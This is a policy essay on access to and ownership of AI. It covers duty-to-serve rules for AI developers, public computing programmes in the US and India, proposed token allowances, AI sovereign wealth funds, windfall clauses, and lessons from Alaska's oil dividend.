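Under this rule, a supplier could legitimately ban distillation but not the building of competing products, because competition isn't a danger that suppliers deserve protection from. OpenAI's reason for dropping Cursor, that Cursor's new owner SpaceX had broken earlier contracts, would count as a real risk, and 76 days was decent notice for a company with other suppliers. But OpenAI was later willing to continue on stricter terms. The rule would have required it to offer such terms in August, although SpaceX might not have accepted them without the threat of a cutoff.

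Shortages need slightly different treatment. A developer that cuts every customer's allowance by 10% because it is short of chips is rationing, but one that cuts a single competitor's allowance almost to zero and leaves everyone else's alone should have to explain why.

### When the reason is security

A duty to serve would give honest applicants a fair hearing. It doesn't have to force a developer to sell a dangerous model to anyone who asks, which would be reckless. An AI developer could keep its right to refuse dangerous customers, just as common carriers were allowed to refuse dangerous goods.

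Even a good check will turn away many honest applicants. Suppose 1,000 organisations ask for a model that can find and exploit security flaws, and ten of them would misuse it. The developer's check catches nine of those ten but also wrongly rejects 5% of the other 990, or about 50, so roughly 85% of the 59 organisations it refuses are harmless.

An appeal could correct most of these mistakes. If it admits 40 of the 50 harmless applicants and one of the nine dangerous ones, 40 more organisations can defend themselves, but the number of dangerous users doubles from one to two. That is probably a good trade for a model that speeds up routine security checks, but clearly not for one that could help someone design a virus. For the latter, a reviewer should admit nobody about whom there is serious doubt. The developer could still offer the guarded version to everyone it turned away.

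Developers can't always publish the details of their checks, because that would help an impostor pass them. The reviewer could see the evidence in private and tell the applicant only the general reason. This process would give applicants less than a court normally would, but more than a bank got in April 2026 if Anthropic hadn't invited it to use Mythos Preview.

Giving every chatbot user a right to a hearing would be excessive. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications for Human Rights*, thinks the danger to those rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can review them. All four conditions may hold for a bank that can't get a model its attackers have. They usually don't hold for someone whose free chatbot stops working, because that person can easily switch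 to another.

### Slow rules and powerful incumbents

Regulators move much more slowly than AI developers. British authorities were already examining the cloud market in 2023 but had imposed no binding rules on its two leaders by December 2026. If the EU designates Amazon and Microsoft that month, the companies will have until June 2027 to comply. An inquiry into GPT-5 alone could easily have outlasted the model, which OpenAI planned to retire after sixteen months. Sitaraman's later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the launch of DeepSeek's model, which he said had matched or beaten American models with a fraction of the resources.

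This is a good argument against regulating the price of a particular model or writing rules that assume today's leader will stay ahead. It is a much weaker argument against rules on notice, reasons and equal treatment, which would apply to whichever developer was ahead. Cloud providers' positions change slowly enough for ordinary competition cases to be worth bringing.

Large companies may also shape the rules in their favour. If complying costs $2m a year, a developer with revenue of $20bn spends 0.01% of it, while one with $20m spends 10%. A duty to serve should therefore apply only to developers above a certain size. Regulators will need the developers' help to decide which abilities are dangerous, and developers could suggest safety standards that only they can meet. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing the proposed standards and letting customers and smaller developers challenge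 them.

### When a government gives the order

None of these laws would have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026. Competition law and the Data Act restrict companies, and a company whose government has ordered it to stop can't keep serving customers just because it owes them notice. Under such an order, an American developer with a European duty to serve would break American law if it supplied its European customers and European law if it refused. Regulators in Brussels would probably have to accept the order as an excuse.

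If a government orders an AI developer to stop serving certain customers, a duty to serve could still require the developer to tell them which authority issued the order and to return their data. It could also prevent the developer from using a narrow order as a pretext to drop customers the order doesn't cover. Only a law that binds the government could require officials to give notice or justify the order before it takes effect.

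## Public computing power and shared ownership of AI

A duty to serve does little for people who can't afford the service. A government can pay for them to use AI, or it can make them part owners of it. Suppose the government gives Ana, who could spend only $20 a month on AI, a free monthly allowance. She can get more done, but she still depends on a supplier, and now also on the government's willingness to pay. If she gets shares in an AI company instead, they may bring her income even if the company's models put her out of work. But a few shares give her no say over the model she rents. Members of the farm electricity cooperatives both used the electricity and owned the wires that delivered it.

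### Public computing in the United States and India

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives American researchers free use of computers that public agencies and companies contribute. UCR Research Computing's *KB008* (2026) also lists credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That would keep 114 chips busy for a year.

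The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but in September NSF set up a centre to run NAIRR permanently. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead the centre with $35m over five years. The money pays for coordination and support, so most of the chips will still have to come from partners.

California has passed a law to create a public computing platform, CalCompute, but has no computers for it. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. It takes effect only when the legislature provides money. A plan is due by 1 January 2027, and in August the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed no plan as filed.

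India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, is much larger. Its five-year budget is ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.15bn at an assumed ₹90 to the dollar. Of this, ₹4,563 crore is for computing, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). The government mostly invites private data centres to bid and then subsidises users it approves, rather than buying chips itself. The subsidy is 40% for most work and 100% for teams building foundation models (large, general-purpose models), according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

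| | NAIRR | CalCompute | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Pilot equal to roughly 5,000 H100s | None yet | Over 45,000 chips on offer in June 2026 |
| Who may use it | US researchers and educators | Not settled | Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students, public bodies |
| Price | Free | Not set | About ₹84 ($0.93) an hour for an H100 |
| Public budget | $35m over five years for the operations centre | None until the legislature acts | ₹10,372 crore over five years |

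India's price for an H100 is 40% below the lowest bid, which was about ₹140 an hour according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government mentions ₹65 an hour in its publicity, but veda.ng, a personal site that checks the programme against parliamentary papers, found that this price applies to weaker chips.

Many of India's chips are idle. veda.ng cites a report in The Economic Times that providers had committed 33,099 chips, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 and users were running only 7,418. Use looks even lower in the official count of hours. By August the government had approved 9.3m chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 45,000 chips could deliver that in under nine days. The count probably leaves out some of the largest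 users, since the start-up Sarvam reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18m chip-hours.

The Colossus cluster that xAI built in Memphis had about 200,000 chips in 2025, more than four times as many as IndiaAI offered a year later. The Colossus chips could also work together on one model, whereas India's are spread across the data centres of 15 providers.

An Indian official told Business Standard in October that domestic demand was too low, so the government would probably encourage providers to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. The government plans to buy five years of computing time on the next 10,000 chips itself and distribute it to applicants. Buying every hour at the average bid of ₹115 would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the programme's whole computing budget, so the government must be planning to buy fewer hours, pay less or raise the budget.

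*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that computing gets cheaper without public help and that India should spend more on collecting data in its many languages. The idle chips seem to support this argument, but they may also be idle because the application process is too difficult, as an Indian think tank warned in 2025. And a start-up that needs chips this year can't wait for prices to fall.

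Neither programme has much evidence on what its users would have done without it. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes students in Utah who tested whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain reliable. In India, Sarvam has launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and public bodies are using 20 AI tools from government competitions. These results are real, but a government deciding whether to expand a programme would learn more by comparing applicants who just qualified with those who just missed out.

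Public computing programmes also send money to the companies that people already depend on. India's providers are mostly Indian, but their chips are foreign, and one of its publicly supported developers, ZenteiQ, trained its models on Google's cloud. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, which get researchers used to their products. In return, researchers get computing they might not otherwise afford, and they can publish what they learn. But a professor who loses her allocation mid-project can't continue her work, so a programme that guaranteed capacity for the length of a project would protect her better than one that depended on donations.

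### An AI allowance for everyone

Frazier proposes a "Token Floor" for Americans. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified suppliers, and everyone would get a monthly allocation to spend on any of those suppliers' models. The money could come from a levy on the largest developers' revenue or from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet connections.

Suppose the allowance covers ten short questions a day for each of 340m Americans. Each question uses 1,000 input tokens, including the earlier conversation, and 500 output tokens. At GPT-6.1 Terra's prices ($1 and $5 per million), a 30-day month costs $0.30 + $0.75 = $1.05. The second row of the table prices the 100-step agent task that cost Ana $10:

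| Monthly allowance | Cost per person per month | Cost for 340m people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten short questions a day | $1.05 | $4.3bn |
| One long agent task | $10.00 | $40.8bn |
| Both | $11.05 | $45.1bn |

These figures assume that everyone uses the whole allowance, that the government gets no discount, and that running the scheme costs nothing. The Universal Service Fund pays out roughly $8bn a year, so it could pay for the questions by redirecting about half of that money, but it could not pay for the agents.

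The cheaper allowance is less useful because free chatbots already answer several questions a day. It would mainly give people some protection if those free plans got worse. The agent task would add more to what Ana already has, and the government could cut the cost by offering it only to people on low incomes. The government would probably have to pay for training too, given that free electricity connections achieved little in Kenya.

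Poorer countries would find even the questions expensive. For India's 1.45 billion people, they would cost about $18bn a year, nearly 16 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, cost a tenth as much as Terra in the document-sorting example. At that ratio, India would pay about $1.8bn a year.

Frazier wants people to be able to spend their tokens with any certified supplier, so that they can switch if one changes its terms. The government could still stop certifying a supplier or cut the token allowance, and it could take a model away from everyone, as it did with Fable 5.

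Libraries and schools can provide access for much less because people share the subscriptions. The United States has about 17,000 public library buildings, and ten $20-a-month subscriptions for each would cost about $41m a year. A librarian could also help a tenant work out what to ask about an eviction notice. But the tenant would have to come during opening hours and may not want to read the notice on a shared computer.

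In September 2025 Estonia began AI Leap, a programme to give about 20,000 secondary-school pupils and 3,000 teachers access to commercial AI tools, and to train the teachers. Pupils get the same tools whatever their parents earn, but schools may find it hard to change supplier once teachers have built lessons around one company's product.

A government can also pay for a model and let people run it themselves. In November India unveiled EKA-1, a model with 26 billion parameters that can work without an internet connection, so no foreign supplier can switch it off. Developers keep the intellectual property in the models India supports, so public funding alone does not make a model public property. The government says it will make the new models available to researchers, students and innovators through its own repository. Such models remain far weaker than the best closed ones.

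### Half of every large AI company

Public wealth funds, which would give people a share in the profits of AI, have unusually wide support. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports such a fund, arguing that as machines create more of the value, wealth will go to whoever owns them.

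Senator Bernie Sanders published a much stronger version in June. His bill would make AI companies with more than $200m in annual sales hand over half their stock as a one-time tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business first. According to the text from Sanders's office, companies would also owe the tax on shares they issued later, so they couldn't dilute the public's half.

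The tax would fall mainly on the rich, who own most of the stock, while everyone would get the same dividend. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares. Sanders argues that this would let the public stop decisions that cause widespread job losses.

Congress could pay out 5% of the fund's average value each year, and Sanders estimated the first dividends at about $1,000 a person. Paying that to 340m people would take $340bn, which would require a fund worth $6.8tn. But the bill forbids the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends the companies pay, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. If the companies paid out 1% of their value, the fund would receive $68bn, or $200 a person. The bill also promises money for housing, health and education.

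Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that six large companies each give the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these shares at about $800bn and object that Altman's fund would eventually run out. They want a permanent fund like Norway's, but an $800bn fund that paid out 5% a year would give each American only about $118 a year. President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. Amodei, of Anthropic, has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax, which would bring in money without making the government a shareholder.

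Making the government a shareholder gives it a reason to protect AI companies from their competitors and customers. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a 2% stake in a company worth $3tn would be worth $60bn. If a duty to serve reduced that company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6bn on a 2% stake and $150bn on a 50% stake. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government with such an interest could protect established companies and slow innovation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want public stakes as insurance against regulation.

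Sanders's bill partly answers this by banning the use of the fund for bailouts. A fund that bought shares in the whole economy, as OpenAI proposes, would also have less at stake in any one company, but it would have fewer votes there. The public therefore can't easily get both control over AI companies and independence from them.

Even with half the votes, the fund's board would give customers less protection than it seems to. It could tell a developer not to cut off small firms without notice, but it could just as easily tell the developer to favour the president's allies. The public could vote the president out, which customers can't do to a company's owners. But under this plan the president, who runs the department that took Fable 5 offline, would also appoint the board.

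No federal AI wealth fund existed by December 2026. Roll Call had described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the Congressional Research Service noted that companies or shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November. Sanders would still have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it.

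India's government may get a stake in an AI company sooner, though a small one. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that the government would receive the stake in return for subsidised computing. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5bn, a 1-2% stake would be worth $15m to $30m.

### Promises of profit and promises of compute

A windfall clause is a contract in which a company agrees in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large compared with the world economy. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). In one of their examples, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

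If world output is $120tn, payments start at a profit of $120bn. A company with a profit of $2tn would pay $10.8bn on the part between $120bn and $1.2tn, plus $160bn on the rest, or about $171bn in total. The promise costs little to make now, because the company will probably never earn that much. If it does, it will have a strong reason to get out of the contract, for instance by moving profits to a subsidiary that never signed. Supporters count on courts to enforce the clause, and a company may also keep its promise to protect its reputation.

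OpenAI's history is a warning for plans to share ownership of AI. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The non-profit may well do better with the shares in most cases, but it gave up its claim to nearly all of the profit if that profit turned out to be enormous, which was the case the cap was meant for.

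Altman's "universal basic compute" is something between a right to use AI and a share in owning it. In 2024 he suggested that everyone might get a slice of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use, sell or donate that slice. Rising AI prices would reduce how much AI a cash dividend could buy, but not the fixed amount of computing power each person receives. People who don't want to use AI could also sell their slice to those who do.

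The holder of a slice can lose most of its value if the supplier changes its terms. Suppose her slice sells for $20 a month, but then the company reserves its new model for paying customers, and buyers will pay only $5 for time on the old one. She can't avoid the loss by selling, because the price has already fallen. She also has no vote in the company. Frazier objects that such a scheme would give one private company far too much control. A slice that several competing companies had to accept would be safer, but it would be almost the same as his Token Floor.

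| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who votes on the company's decisions | What a person can do if a supplier changes its terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Floor | Developers through a levy, or an existing public fund | Each new month | The owners | Use another certified supplier |
| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of large AI companies | Congress's yearly payout | The fund's board, with half the stock | Complain to the board or elected officials |
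| Windfall clause | Companies that sign | Profit above a share of world output | The owners | Nothing under the clause |
| Universal basic compute | The developer, or whoever buys the slices | Each new allocation | The owners | Sell the slice, probably for less |

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its natural resources since 1982. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, which invests them in shares, bonds and property around the world. By 2025 the fund held more than $80bn. Almost everyone, including children, who has lived in the state for a full calendar year and intends to stay gets the same amount.

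Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that Alaska's dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, although opponents of such payments often worry that people will stop working. They compared Alaska after 1982 with an average of other states that had closely matched it before then. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have cut their hours, but Alaskans also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff.

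This is good evidence that a dividend of one or two thousand dollars doesn't lead people to quit work in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on, which people would need if AI took most of their work.

Alaska's fund also shows how easily politicians can cut a dividend. The state constitution protects the money in the fund itself but not the yearly payment. Oil revenue fell in the mid-2010s, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, reducing each resident's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the next year. Each resident got $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend was also $1,000, but after inflation the 2025 payment was worth less than a third as much.

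Alaska can now draw about 5% of the fund's value each year, or roughly $4bn. In 2025 it could have paid each of about 600,000 recipients more than $6,000, but it spent most of the money on public services. That may have been a reasonable choice in a state with no income tax. But anyone who relied on the dividend to pay rent depended on the legislature, which could change the amount. Setting the dividend by a formula in the constitution would protect people better, although it would leave less money for schools and hospitals in a bad year.

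An AI fund would have less bargaining power than Alaska has with oil companies, which have to drill in Alaska to get its oil. An AI developer can build its next data centre elsewhere, so Sanders's bill includes rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax. Only a few countries could set up such a fund. A shopkeeper in Nairobi who pays for a chatbot would help fund a dividend for Americans and receive none of it.

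Supporters of dividends can fairly reply that money also gives people choices. If a translator's AI supplier raises its price, an extra $1,000 a year could help her pay to switch to a rival. In Emerson's terms, she is less dependent on the supplier because she can afford an alternative. But a dividend can't reduce dependence where no alternative exists. For example, a security team that fails a developer's checks won't get the strongest model, however large its dividend.
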